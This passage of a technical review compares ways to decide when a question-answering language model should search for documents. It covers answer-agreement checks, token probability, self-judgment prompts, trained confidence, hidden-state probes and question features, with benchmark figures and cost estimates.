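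*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, along with missing facts and faulty reasoning. Suppose a minister resigns a month after a model's training data ends. The direct answer names the old minister, and the self-written passage describes the same person's career. Both would have been correct when the data ended, so the model's confidence and consistency can't reveal the change. Qwen2.5-7B made this kind of error in the test by Zhou and colleagues, answering that Joe Biden won the 2024 US presidential election. A second answer from memory can correct such an error only by luck, but a search can correct it easily.

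A common misconception or a strong association can make both answers wrong in the same way. Many people attribute the remark "Let them eat cake" to Marie Antoinette, although there is no good evidence that she said it. A model that has learned the story may name her in its direct answer and then repeat the error in a passage about the French court. The error about Ian Fleming seems to have a similar origin, since the title suggests a spy novel and Fleming is the most famous author of spy novels. A passage that began by naming him would probably go on to discuss the Cold War and James Bond, which would make the answer look better supported without testing it.

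A passage may be more likely to correct such an error when the subject is well known. Huang and colleagues ranked all possible first tokens by probability for 500 confident errors from each of two models. On TriviaQA, the median rank of the right answer's first token was 5 or 6. On PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, it was 16 for one model and 42 for the other. A different prompt might therefore produce the right answer on well-known subjects, where it often ranks near the top, but the model may be unable to produce a better answer on obscure ones.

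Both answers can be wrong in the same way when the model has learned only some of the facts a multi-step question requires. Suppose a question asks which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director. The model has learned that the director is English but not where she was born, so it fills in a likely guess, London, and answers "the Thames". The passage it writes as context starts from the same true fact, makes the same guess, and leads to the same answer. The true part of the passage makes the guess more convincing.

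In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) tested this effect by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 160 three-step questions from retrieved documents, with none, one, two or all three of the intermediate facts added to the prompt. Lathkar measured how well confident wording predicted that a more elaborate retrieval system would do better on the same question, a rough sign that the first answer was poor. The score, where 0.5 means no relation, rose from 0.613 with no added facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. Lathkar concludes that a single confirmed fact leads the model to fill in the rest too confidently.

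The evidence for this is weak. With 160 questions, a rise of 0.04 could easily be chance, and the score doesn't directly measure whether the answer was wrong. Without retrieved documents, adding one fact gave a score of 0.534, which was not reliably different from 0.5. The agreement check compares answers before any documents are retrieved, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same effect there. The simpler problem, that both answers may rest on the same guess, doesn't depend on this effect.

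Reliable sources sometimes disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) collects 1,094 questions for which authoritative sources support at least two different accounts. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, for example, and others as 27 August. The researchers asked 32 models to answer without any documents. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, gave only one on 45.3%, and failed on the remaining 2.4%. Larger models did better. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions with both accounts rose from 1.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 32.3% for the 397-billion-parameter model.

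Pan and colleagues also counted the documents in their collection that supported each account. Widely supported accounts tended to crowd out rarer ones. A model that has learned only the common account will probably give it both times, so the answer will pass the agreement check with no sign of a dispute. A model that has learned both might give one date directly and write the other into its passage. That mismatch would trigger a search, which is better because the documents may show that sources disagree. Exact match would not register the missed dispute or the benefit of the search, because it accepts any answer on the official list.

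### How much applies to the agreement check

Most of these findings come from resampling, so applying them to the agreement check is an inference. Chen and colleagues found that about half of the agreed answers in PAIRS were wrong by exact match, but they didn't resample those errors, so it is unknown how many were consistent in Tan and colleagues' sense.

The evidence from factual questions is the most applicable here. Tan and colleagues found consistent errors in Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a model and question set that Chen and colleagues also used. Huang and colleagues used TriviaQA with models of a similar size. Neither study shows how often a model that repeats an error in short answers gives a different answer after writing its own passage. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* doesn't show this either, because its counts don't identify which direct errors would recur if the model were sampled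 again.

The inference needs little experimental support for outdated facts, because neither the direct answer nor the self-written passage can reflect events after training. The findings on reasoning are the least certain to carry over, since they come from maths and multiple-choice questions.

How many errors can go undetected also depends on how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Models have improved at this. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on its test of factual recall, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. As of late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, lists a top score of 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon, and a lowest hallucination rate of 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is the share of wrong answers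 among all responses that were not right, including refusals, rather than among all questions.

The published figures allow a worst-case estimate for two models. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. In the worst case, the system searches whenever the model declines to answer, and every other direct answer, right or wrong, matches the answer from self-written context. About 76% of the accepted answers would then be right for Claude Fable 5.1, and over 90% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

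In this worst case, comparing the two answers would have added nothing, since searching only when the model declines to answer gives the same result and requires only one short answer. If a model seldom answers wrongly, a second answer can catch few errors, and the model may well make those same errors in both answers.

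## How the check compares with other retrieval triggers

The agreement check uses only the text of two answers, so it works with any model, but the model has to write a passage before the system can decide whether to retrieve. Other triggers use the token probabilities of one answer, the model's own judgment of whether it needs help, its internal activity, or only the question. No one appears to have tested any of them against the agreement check with the same model, prompts and questions, so they can only be compared indirectly.

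### The probability of a single answer

The closest rival comes from the researchers who proposed the check. In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen and colleagues have the model answer once and compute the uncertainty of that answer,

u = −(1/T) log P(a | q),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer a, and P(a | q) is the product of their probabilities. The system searches when u exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 is stricter than it looks, because the system then skips the search only if the tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 0.99.

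Suppose the model answers "Honeysuckle Rose" in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.999 and 0.995. Their logarithms are −0.0202, −0.0010 and −0.0050, so u is 0.0262 / 3 = 0.009, and the system returns the answer. If the first token had a probability of 0.90, u would be 0.037 and the system would search.

Dividing by T stops long answers from scoring as uncertain merely because they are long, but it also lowers the score when only one word is uncertain. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.92 has a u of 0.083 and triggers a search. If that token sits among nine others with probabilities near 1, u falls to 0.008 and the system skips the search, even if the uncertain token is the surname or the year. The score can also be too high when only the wording is uncertain. If a model can give the correct date but splits its probability between "4 July" and "July 4", its first token has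 a probability of about 0.5, and the system searches unnecessarily.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a threshold of 0.01, the system retrieved for 83.9% of questions and scored 37.79 exact match (EM), compared with 37.84 when it ran the same double search on every question. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 raised the retrieval rate to 92.4% but hardly changed the score, which was 37.87.

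The 72-billion-parameter model scored higher with the trigger (40.46) than with retrieval every time (39.84). It used a threshold of 0.005 and retrieved for 75.0% of questions. Nearly all of the gain came from TriviaQA (+2.44 points) and WebQuestions (+1.72), where the model's scores from memory alone were already close to its scores with ordinary retrieval, or better.

The fairest available way to compare the agreement check with another trigger is to measure each against its own always-retrieve run. The table shows this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter model on the five question sets that both papers use, with the token-probability threshold at 0.01.

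| Question set | Agreement check: skip rate | Change in EM | Token probability: skip rate | Change in EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.6% | −1.47 | 19.0% | −1.25 |
| NaturalQA | 17.2% | −0.55 | 12.5% | −0.94 |
| WebQuestions | 21.4% | +1.08 | 18.9% | +1.33 |
| SQuAD | 13.7% | −1.15 | 8.8% | −0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 38.4% | +0.14 | 21.3% | +0.69 |
| Average | 23.3% | −0.39 | 16.1% | −0.05 |

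Token probability lost less accuracy on average, but it also skipped fewer searches, and a trigger that skips fewer can be limited to questions where skipping is least likely to cause a wrong answer. The second paper's direct answers also scored about 3 EM points higher, so skipping a search reduces accuracy less.

Comparing each trigger with random skipping at its own rate removes some of this difference. Skipping 23.3% of searches at random would have lost about 4.0 points in the first paper, and the agreement check avoided about 90% of that loss. Skipping 16.1% at random would have lost 2.4 points in the second, and token probability avoided about 98% of that loss. This suggests that token probability is at least as good a trigger, though only a test at equal skip rates could show whether it is.

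The difference in cost is clearer. At the prices and text lengths used earlier, a question that skips the search costs 22.5 units with token probability and 308 with the agreement check. In a system that searches only with the question, token probability breaks even when it skips 3% of searches, and the agreement check when it skips 40%. With the double search, both cost about 1,270 units per question, but the agreement check has to skip 24.5% of searches to match the cost of token probability, which skips 16.1%.

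Token probability doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that using it to detect wrong answers a model gives every time was little different from guessing. Some commercial services also don't report token probabilities, so the method can't be used with them.

### Asking the model whether it needs to search

A system can also ask the model directly whether to retrieve. Chen and colleagues tested a prompt that asks whether external information is needed to answer the question accurately and allows only "Yes" or "No". *RetrievalQA* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval triggers, used a similar prompt.

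The 7-billion-parameter model triggered retrieval on only 0.1% of questions, although its answers from memory were correct by exact match (EM) just 22.8% of the time. This suggests extreme overconfidence, though the model may simply have tended to reply "No" to this prompt, which would make it no more useful as a trigger. The system scored 22.85 EM, almost the same as the model without retrieval. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (2024) had already reported that Vicuna, an early open-weight chat model, hardly ever triggered retrieval when it had to judge its own knowledge.

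The 72-billion-parameter model triggered retrieval on 51.4% of questions. It was overconfident, since it skipped retrieval on the other 48.6% but could answer only 31.9% of all questions from memory. At least a third of its answers without retrieval must therefore have failed exact match. But its choices were far from random: it triggered retrieval on 88.7% of the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA and only 27.8% of the TriviaQA questions.

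Chen and colleagues rank this judge below token probability, which seems a little harsh. With the large model as both judge and answerer, the system scored 38.54 EM, compared with 38.83 for ordinary retrieval on every question. It skipped nearly half the searches and lost 0.29 points, while skipping at random would have lost about 3.4. The token-probability system scored 1.9 points higher than the judge's system, but about half of that gap came from the double search, which the judge's system apparently didn't use.

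The judge did much worse when the small model gave the answers. EM fell to 32.02, compared with 35.81 for ordinary retrieval on every question. The large model judged whether external information was needed, presumably without information about what the small model could recall. A system that leaves this decision to a stronger model will therefore skip searches that the weaker one needs.

Asking a model about a specific answer works better than asking it about a question. P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability the model assigns to "true". *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports that this method predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, compared with only 0.50 to 0.59 when the model had to write down a confidence rating. A model's token probabilities can therefore contain useful information about its errors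 that it doesn't express in words.

The same tests include a rough stand-in for the agreement check. The share of 20 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80. Recording only whether the answer at temperature 0 matched the most common sample reduced the AUROC to between 0.53 and 0.68. A yes-or-no comparison discards the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one, and the agreement check discards it too. (The estimate for PAIRS was higher, at about 0.72, but it came from other questions and a check that changes the prompt.)

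P(True) works better on some datasets than others. For answers given after retrieval, *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.69 overall but 0.49 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where wrong answers often look plausible from memory.

For models that reason at length, checking only once at the start may be too early. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes a trigger that runs between reasoning steps, in chains of 12,000 to 25,000 tokens. It combines the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, a measure of how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and a test of whether the reasoning is sound. Like the agreement check, it doesn't need token probabilities.

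### Training a model to ask for help

If a model can't judge its own knowledge, training may teach it to. An early example is ADAPT-LLM, which Labruna, Campos and Azkune built from Llama 2 7B in *When to Retrieve* (2024). They had the model answer tens of thousands of questions from memory. When it was right, they used the question and its answer as a training example. When it was wrong, they made one example that taught it to reply with a special token requesting a search, and another that taught it to answer the question from a passage. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

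On PopQA, the version of ADAPT-LLM trained on SQuAD triggered a search for 83.9% of questions and got 38.2% right overall, compared with 36.6% for a version trained to use a passage every time. When it answered from memory, it was right 62.9% of the time, and giving it a passage for those questions lowered accuracy to 57.7%. In PAIRS, when the direct answer matched the answer from self-written context, it was right about half the time. ADAPT-LLM's decisions to skip retrieval therefore look more reliable, although it skipped fewer searches and was tested on different questions.

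The training examples reflect the original model's knowledge, so a newer model would need new examples and another round of training. With the agreement check, a developer can start using it on a new model the same day.

More recent work trains the model to report its confidence honestly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model finish each answer with a confidence p between 0 and 1. They gave it a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is c, the expected reward is

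c(2p − p²) − (1 − c)p² = 2cp − p²,

which is highest when p = c. A model that claims 0.9 when its chance is 0.3 can expect 0.54 − 0.81 = −0.27, while an honest 0.3 earns 0.09.

Before training, the model stated a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 3.9% afterwards. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before training and by less than 5 afterwards. Accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%, so training improved the model's assessment of its answers much more than the answers themselves.

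Guo and colleagues also trained a version that writes a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact, which lets a system search before the model commits to an answer. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 without it. Writing the marker therefore pays when

3.5c > 5c − 2(1 − c),

that is, when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The four rewards thus work as a retrieval threshold, and a developer could move it by changing them.

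A small classifier that reads the model's internal state near the marker decides whether to search. On held-out questions, this system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88.2%) to retrieval, compared with 15.1% before training. About one in six of its searches went to an answer that was already right. The reconstructed figures for PAIRS are similar, at 85% of wrong answers and about one search in eight, but both sets of figures depend on the share of questions the model answered correctly.

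The marker version also raised accuracy on six question sets from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of this gain may be unrelated to uncertainty, because the share of replies that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### Reading the model's internal state

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In *CTRLA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to confidence. They gave a model the same statements twice, telling it once to pretend to be a confident person and once to pretend to be an unconfident one, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The main direction of the differences in layer l is that layer's confidence vector, v_l.

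As the model writes an answer, the system scores each token k by how far its hidden state h_{k,l} points along this direction, averaged over the L layers:

score(k) = (1/L) Σ h_{k,l} · v_l.

The system rescales the token scores and searches if any falls below a threshold, ignoring words such as "the" and anything already in the question. One doubtful name can therefore trigger a search, whereas in *Decide Then Retrieve* the other tokens' scores can offset its low score.

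Liu and colleagues also extracted a vector for honesty and added a small multiple of it to the hidden states to make the model less likely to invent an answer. The model then refused more often and was confident in its refusals. The system therefore searches when it finds a typical refusal phrase, and the agreement check needs the same safeguard.

With Llama 2 7B, CtrlA scored 34.3 EM on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 30.2 and 27.9 for SeaKR, an earlier system that also monitors internal states. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the trigger, because CtrlA also rewrites its queries and can search several times per question. In Liu and colleagues' main test, which used another 7-billion-parameter model, CtrlA averaged fewer searches per question than DRAGIN, a system based on token probabilities, on 2WikiMultiHopQA (2.0 against 2.8) but more on HotpotQA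 (3.3 against 3.0), although they report that it searches less often than its rivals.

A direct test of the confidence vector used only 100 questions. The vector correctly identified 47 of 50 answerable questions and 42 of 50 unanswerable ones. But the researchers wrote the answerable questions and took the unanswerable ones from an existing set, so the two groups may have differed in obvious ways. A question that no one can answer is also easier to recognise than an ordinary question about a fact the model hasn't learned.

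Other evidence on hidden states is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them was the best of their methods at detecting errors that a model repeats. In *Knowing Without Naming*, a similar classifier had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, below that of P(True).

In *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) propose reading two signals from the hidden states instead of one. The first estimates how often a fact appeared in the training data, and a low count would trigger a search. The second estimates how evenly the training data was split between competing answers, and a high value would make the model reason for longer. They use the example of a football club's head coach. The training data may barely cover a small club such as Forest Green Rovers, but it contains a succession of names for Chelsea.

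The agreement check can't make this distinction, because the two answers can differ both when the model is guessing and when it is choosing between names it knows. When the question is about a job whose holder changes over time, though, searching in both cases may be better, because the model's knowledge may be out of date.

Dey and colleagues haven't yet tested the two signals they propose. Their preliminary results, on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, come from existing uncertainty scores, so they support only selective retrieval in general. Accuracy was 3.3 points higher than with retrieving every time when semantic entropy triggered retrieval, and 2.1 points higher when a score based on token entropy did.

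### Deciding from the question alone

A trigger that uses only the question can run before the model writes anything. One such rule triggers a search if the Wikipedia page for the question's subject gets few views, because models recall facts about famous subjects better. When Labruna and colleagues fitted this rule to Llama 2 7B, the best threshold sent 99.86% of the PopQA questions to search, because the model recalled so little that almost no subject was famous enough to skip it.

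Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested 27 features in seven groups, including page views, how often a name occurs in a large text collection, how many facts a public database holds about it, and the type and complexity of the question. For each question set, they trained a classifier on these features to predict whether to search. Llama 3.1 8B generated the answers.

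The features saved a lot of computation. On Natural Questions, a system that used page views needed about 0.018 petaFLOPs per question, nearly all of it for the final answer. A petaFLOP is 10^15 arithmetic operations. A trigger based on token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, needed 0.027 petaFLOPs. DRAGIN needed 0.261, and Rowen, which compares answers across languages or models, needed 1.865.

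Marina and colleagues conclude that features such as page views and word frequency match uncertainty scores in accuracy. On SQuAD, the page-view trigger searched for every question, so its results were the same as constant retrieval. On TriviaQA, where retrieval lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, the word-frequency trigger searched for only 4% of questions and scored 63.2%. These results suggest that the classifiers mainly learned whether retrieval helped on a question set as a whole, which an engineer could find out by running a few hundred questions with and without retrieval.

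The best combination of features reached 12.2% on MuSiQue, compared with 10.6% for the best uncertainty scores, a difference of eight questions out of 500. The combination also saved no searches, because one group of features measures the relevance of the retrieved passages, which the system must fetch first.

### Whether simple scores match elaborate pipelines

The broadest comparison comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were published pipelines, and 27 were general uncertainty scores that they turned into triggers by training a classifier on each dataset. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the accepted answer. The table averages their results over three datasets of simple questions (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA) and three of multi-hop questions (2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA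 and MuSiQue). Adaptive-RAG uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. FLARE searches whenever the model writes a token with low probability.

| Method | Simple questions right | Multi-hop questions right | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest token entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
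| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SeaKR | 44.3% | 31.3% | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Rowen (across models) | 44.9% | 30.1% | 32.4 | 7.8 |
| Perfect trigger, one search | 56.8% | 37.5% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

On simple questions, using the entropy of a single answer to trigger retrieval did as well as any pipeline in the table, with a fraction of the computation. On multi-hop questions it fell about four points behind DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG, a larger gap than the researchers' description of "comparable" performance suggests. The pipelines' advantage seems to come from searching several times rather than from deciding better when to search. IRCoT, which always searches and keeps searching as it reasons, got 34.3% of the multi-hop questions right. The entropy trigger searched for at least 95% of the questions in each multi-hop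 set, so it avoided very few searches there.

AUROC measures the retrieval decision separately from the rest of the system. Average token entropy scored between 0.62 and 0.74 at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. DRAGIN scored between 0.46 and 0.58, and the three versions of Rowen between 0.41 and 0.51. Rowen is the method in the study most similar to the agreement check, because it also looks for inconsistent answers, and its signal was no better than guessing. The reconstructed score of 0.72 for PAIRS would be near the top of the entropy range, but it comes from a different model and different questions.

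Counts of model calls understate the computing needed for some uncertainty scores, which measure how similar several sampled answers are. The listed calls for these scores equal one answer plus one for each search, so the count must leave out the extra samples. In Marina and colleagues' study, one of these scores used almost four times as much computing as token entropy on Natural Questions, although the listed number of calls was about the same.

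All the triggers fell well short of a perfect one, and they did worse on questions from real users. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested 1,659 factual questions from users of a commercial system, and annotators rated each answer's usefulness from 0 to 1. Usefulness averaged 0.442 without retrieval and 0.736 with retrieval every time. Using average token entropy as the trigger cut searches by 58%, but usefulness fell to 0.601, only slightly above the 0.57 or so expected from skipping the same share of searches at random. A perfect trigger could have skipped 52% of the searches and scored 0.743.

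Users' questions are also less tidy than benchmark questions. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports that retrieval turned right answers into wrong ones somewhat more often for human-written questions, particularly those with grammatical errors.

Comparisons like these can mislead when one trigger searches more often than another, because extra searches usually raise accuracy. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore let each trigger use retrieved documents for half the questions. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 2,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. On HotpotQA, choosing the questions at random gave 27.9% accuracy. Choosing them by the model's lowest token confidence gave 32.7%, as did a trained classifier that combined several signals, and choosing them by features of the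 question alone gave 31.9%. A perfect choice would have given 45.9%.

No trigger was best in every case. Question features did best on MuSiQue, with 9.8% against 8.4% for token entropy, and the best trigger on HotpotQA varied with the model and the search method. The triggers differed little from each other, and all fell far short of a perfect one, which agrees with the findings of Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

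Qian and colleagues also found that a threshold chosen on one half of the questions didn't reliably keep searches within the budget on the other half. Searches exceeded it in 29% of tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 66% on the other two sets, though usually by only a few points. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved trained triggers from one question set to another, accuracy seldom fell by more than 4%, but the systems tended to search more.

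The agreement check avoids this problem because it has no numerical threshold to set, but this also makes it hard for an engineer to adjust to a budget. Its skip rate depends on the questions, and an engineer can change it only by altering the prompts or the test for whether two answers match.

The last table counts the model calls that each trigger needs when it decides not to search, including the call that produces the answer.

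| Trigger | What it reads | Model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement check (PAIRS) | Text of two answers | 3, one of them a long passage | High cost, and it accepts errors that both answers share |
| Token probability (*Decide Then Retrieve*) | Token probabilities of one answer | 1 | Accepts confident errors, and some services hide the probabilities |
| Yes-or-no question to the model | The model's verdict on the question | 2 | Small models almost never ask for help |
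| P(True) | Probability that the model calls its answer true | 2 | Close to guessing on some multi-hop questions |
| Agreement among samples | Text of many answers | About 10 to 20 | High cost, and it accepts errors that the model repeats |
| Trained search request (ADAPT-LLM) | A special token in the reply | 1 | Each new model needs its own training |
| Trained confidence (Guo and colleagues) | Confidence stated after the answer | 1 | Needs training and a threshold |
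| Confidence vector (CtrlA) | Hidden states of each token | 1 | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Question features (Marina and colleagues) | The question and outside statistics | 1 | Mostly learns whether a whole question set benefits from search |

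## Ways to make the check less dependent on one model

Most retrieval triggers rely on one model's answers, probabilities or hidden states, so they can miss an error that the model makes every time. Researchers have tried adding evidence from a second language, a second model or extra training. None of them tested their method as an addition to PAIRS, so its value there has to be inferred from results on other systems.

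### Asking in another language or asking another model

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, designed the Rowen trigger because a model can give the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question. In the version that compares languages, the model first reasons its way to an answer. It then rewrites the question in k = 6 ways, answers each version in English, translates each version into Chinese and answers that too. Finally, it judges whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing. The score is

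Z_CL = (1/k) Σ C_j,

where C_j is 1 if pair j matches and 0 if it doesn't. If four of the six pairs match, the score is 0.67, and if three match it is 0.5. The best threshold was 0.6, so the system would keep its first answer in the first case and search the web in the second.

Another version compares the model's six English answers with those of a second model, Qwen-Max. Its score, Z_CM, has the same form, with a best threshold of 0.8. The hybrid version adds the two,

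Z = Z_CL + α × Z_CM,

and worked best when α was 1, which weights languages and models equally. After a search, the model revises its first answer in light of the evidence, whereas PAIRS discards its earlier answers.

The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo. TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw popular falsehoods from models, and a fine-tuned model scored the answers for truthfulness. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. LUQ is an earlier method based on the consistency of sampled answers.

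| System | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 47.9% | 61.4% |
| LUQ | 55.1% | 71.0% |
| Rowen, two languages | 57.4% | 74.0% |
| Rowen, two models | 56.3% | 72.4% |
| Rowen, hybrid | 59.3% | 75.6% |

Ding and colleagues report that Rowen beat its strongest rival on TruthfulQA by 16.74%, but this is a relative gain over a method that scored 50.8%. LUQ scored higher than that method, and Rowen led LUQ by 4.3 percentage points, or about 8% in relative terms.

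The hybrid ran a search for only 23% of TruthfulQA questions and 20% of StrategyQA questions. Its judgments of whether an answer was wrong were correct 59% of the time on TruthfulQA and 73% on StrategyQA. If Rowen's first answers were about as accurate as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, calling every TruthfulQA answer wrong would have been correct 52% of the time, and calling every StrategyQA answer right would have been correct 61% of the time, so the detector was only somewhat better than a constant guess.

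Rowen scored 57.4% on TruthfulQA with Chinese as the second language, 52.3% with French and 50.6% with German. Ding and colleagues suggest that more distant languages reveal more errors because their cultures differ more. However, they don't report how often each language triggered a search, so Rowen may have scored higher with Chinese partly because it searched more often.

A disagreement between languages can also mean that the model is poor at one of them. Ding and colleagues left Llama models out of their cross-language tests because the models' Chinese was weak. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested Rowen with Llama 3.1 8B and found its signal no better than guessing. The model's weak Chinese may explain part of that result, though the version of Rowen that compares two models did no better in their tests.

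Rowen also makes many model calls. Ding and colleagues count four to eight per question, depending on the version and the question set. They must be counting each batch of requests as one call, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues counted 32.4 for the two-model version. PAIRS could use the same idea at lower cost by taking its second answer from a different model, with no passage. At the prices used earlier, a short answer from a model ten times as expensive would cost 225 units, still less than the 285 for the self-written passage and the answer based on it.

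### Reading a second model's hidden states

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time and put them to Llama 3.1 70B, which consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. A single Llama answer would match Qwen's error somewhat more often, because they counted an error as consistent only when 16 answers matched.

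The benefit of adding a second model depends on how often it makes the same errors as the first. In an invented example, 100 answers have passed the agreement check, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. A second model gives the same answer for 64 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. If the system searches whenever the models differ, it accepts 66 answers, 97% of them right, and runs 34 searches, 16 of them on answers that were already right. If the second model instead repeated 10 of the 20 wrong answers, the system would accept 74 answers, and only 86% would be right.

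Tan and colleagues didn't ask the second model for an answer. They had it read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from its hidden states whether the answer was wrong. A second probe did the same with the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. The combined score is

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V,

where s_M comes from the answering model and s_V from the verifier, as they call the second model. They chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, by trying values on held-out questions.

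The table gives the AUROC on consistent errors. The researchers trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, which is a fairer guide to performance on new questions than testing on questions like those in the training set.

| Answering model | SciQ, own state only | SciQ, with verifier | TriviaQA, own state only | TriviaQA, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.729 | 0.829 | 0.740 | 0.802 |
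| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.743 | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.777 | 0.846 | 0.693 | 0.787 |

The gains of 0.05 to 0.10 are large for errors that semantic entropy could hardly detect. Some of the improvement probably comes from the verifier storing more facts, since it was usually the larger model. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the answering model's own state gave 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 if it was another Qwen model and 0.845 if it was a Llama model, so using a different family helped slightly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, so the score did not use the answering model's state.

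This last result could help developers who get answers from a commercial service. They can't read that model's hidden states, but they could run an open-weight verifier on its answers. The verifier processes each answer once and generates no text, so it needs far less computation than Rowen. However, training the probe requires a few thousand answers marked right or wrong, and a developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter verifier might do better to have that model answer the questions.

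The 9.6% figure comes from two models trained by different companies and may not hold for other pairs. If a company trains one model on text written by another, the training data includes the other model's false answers. Two models can also learn the same misconception from the same web pages, or share an outdated fact because their training data ends at about the same time. Tan and colleagues didn't test models trained on each other's outputs, so how much more their errors overlap is unknown. A developer can measure the overlap for a given pair by asking the second model questions that the first is known to answer incorrectly.

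### Training a model to check its own facts

Another approach still uses one model but trains it to do the checking. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called VeriFY. Each training example starts with the model answering a question. A larger model then writes a related question that tests the answer, for instance by rewording the original or asking about something the answer implies. The model being trained answers this second question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original again with the second question and its answer included in the context. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. If they aren't, the example ends with the model declining to answer.

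This is close to the agreement check, but it uses a short question and answer instead of the passage. After training, the model writes all these steps itself before it replies.

Training on such examples could teach the model its own false answers. Altinisik and colleagues therefore left the wrong answers in the text but excluded them from the training objective. If H_j is 1 when step j contains a false answer and 0 otherwise, the model learns by minimising

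L = −Σ_{j: H_j = 0} log P(step j | question and earlier steps).

The model thus sees the false answer and learns to write the verdict that follows it, without learning to write the false answer.

The models have 2 to 12 billion parameters and were trained on TriviaQA. The table compares two of them with self-consistency, which here means declining to answer when sampled answers disagree.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
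|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-consistency | 54.9% | 6.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, VeriFY | 60.9% | 9.8% | 29.3% |

VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers of both models. For Gemma, it did only slightly better than self-consistency, so its main advantage was not needing repeated sampling. For Qwen, it kept more right answers than self-consistency but also more wrong ones.

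Altinisik and colleagues trained the models to decline, but a system could search instead. With Gemma, it would search on 16% of questions, and the original model had answered about 30% of those correctly.

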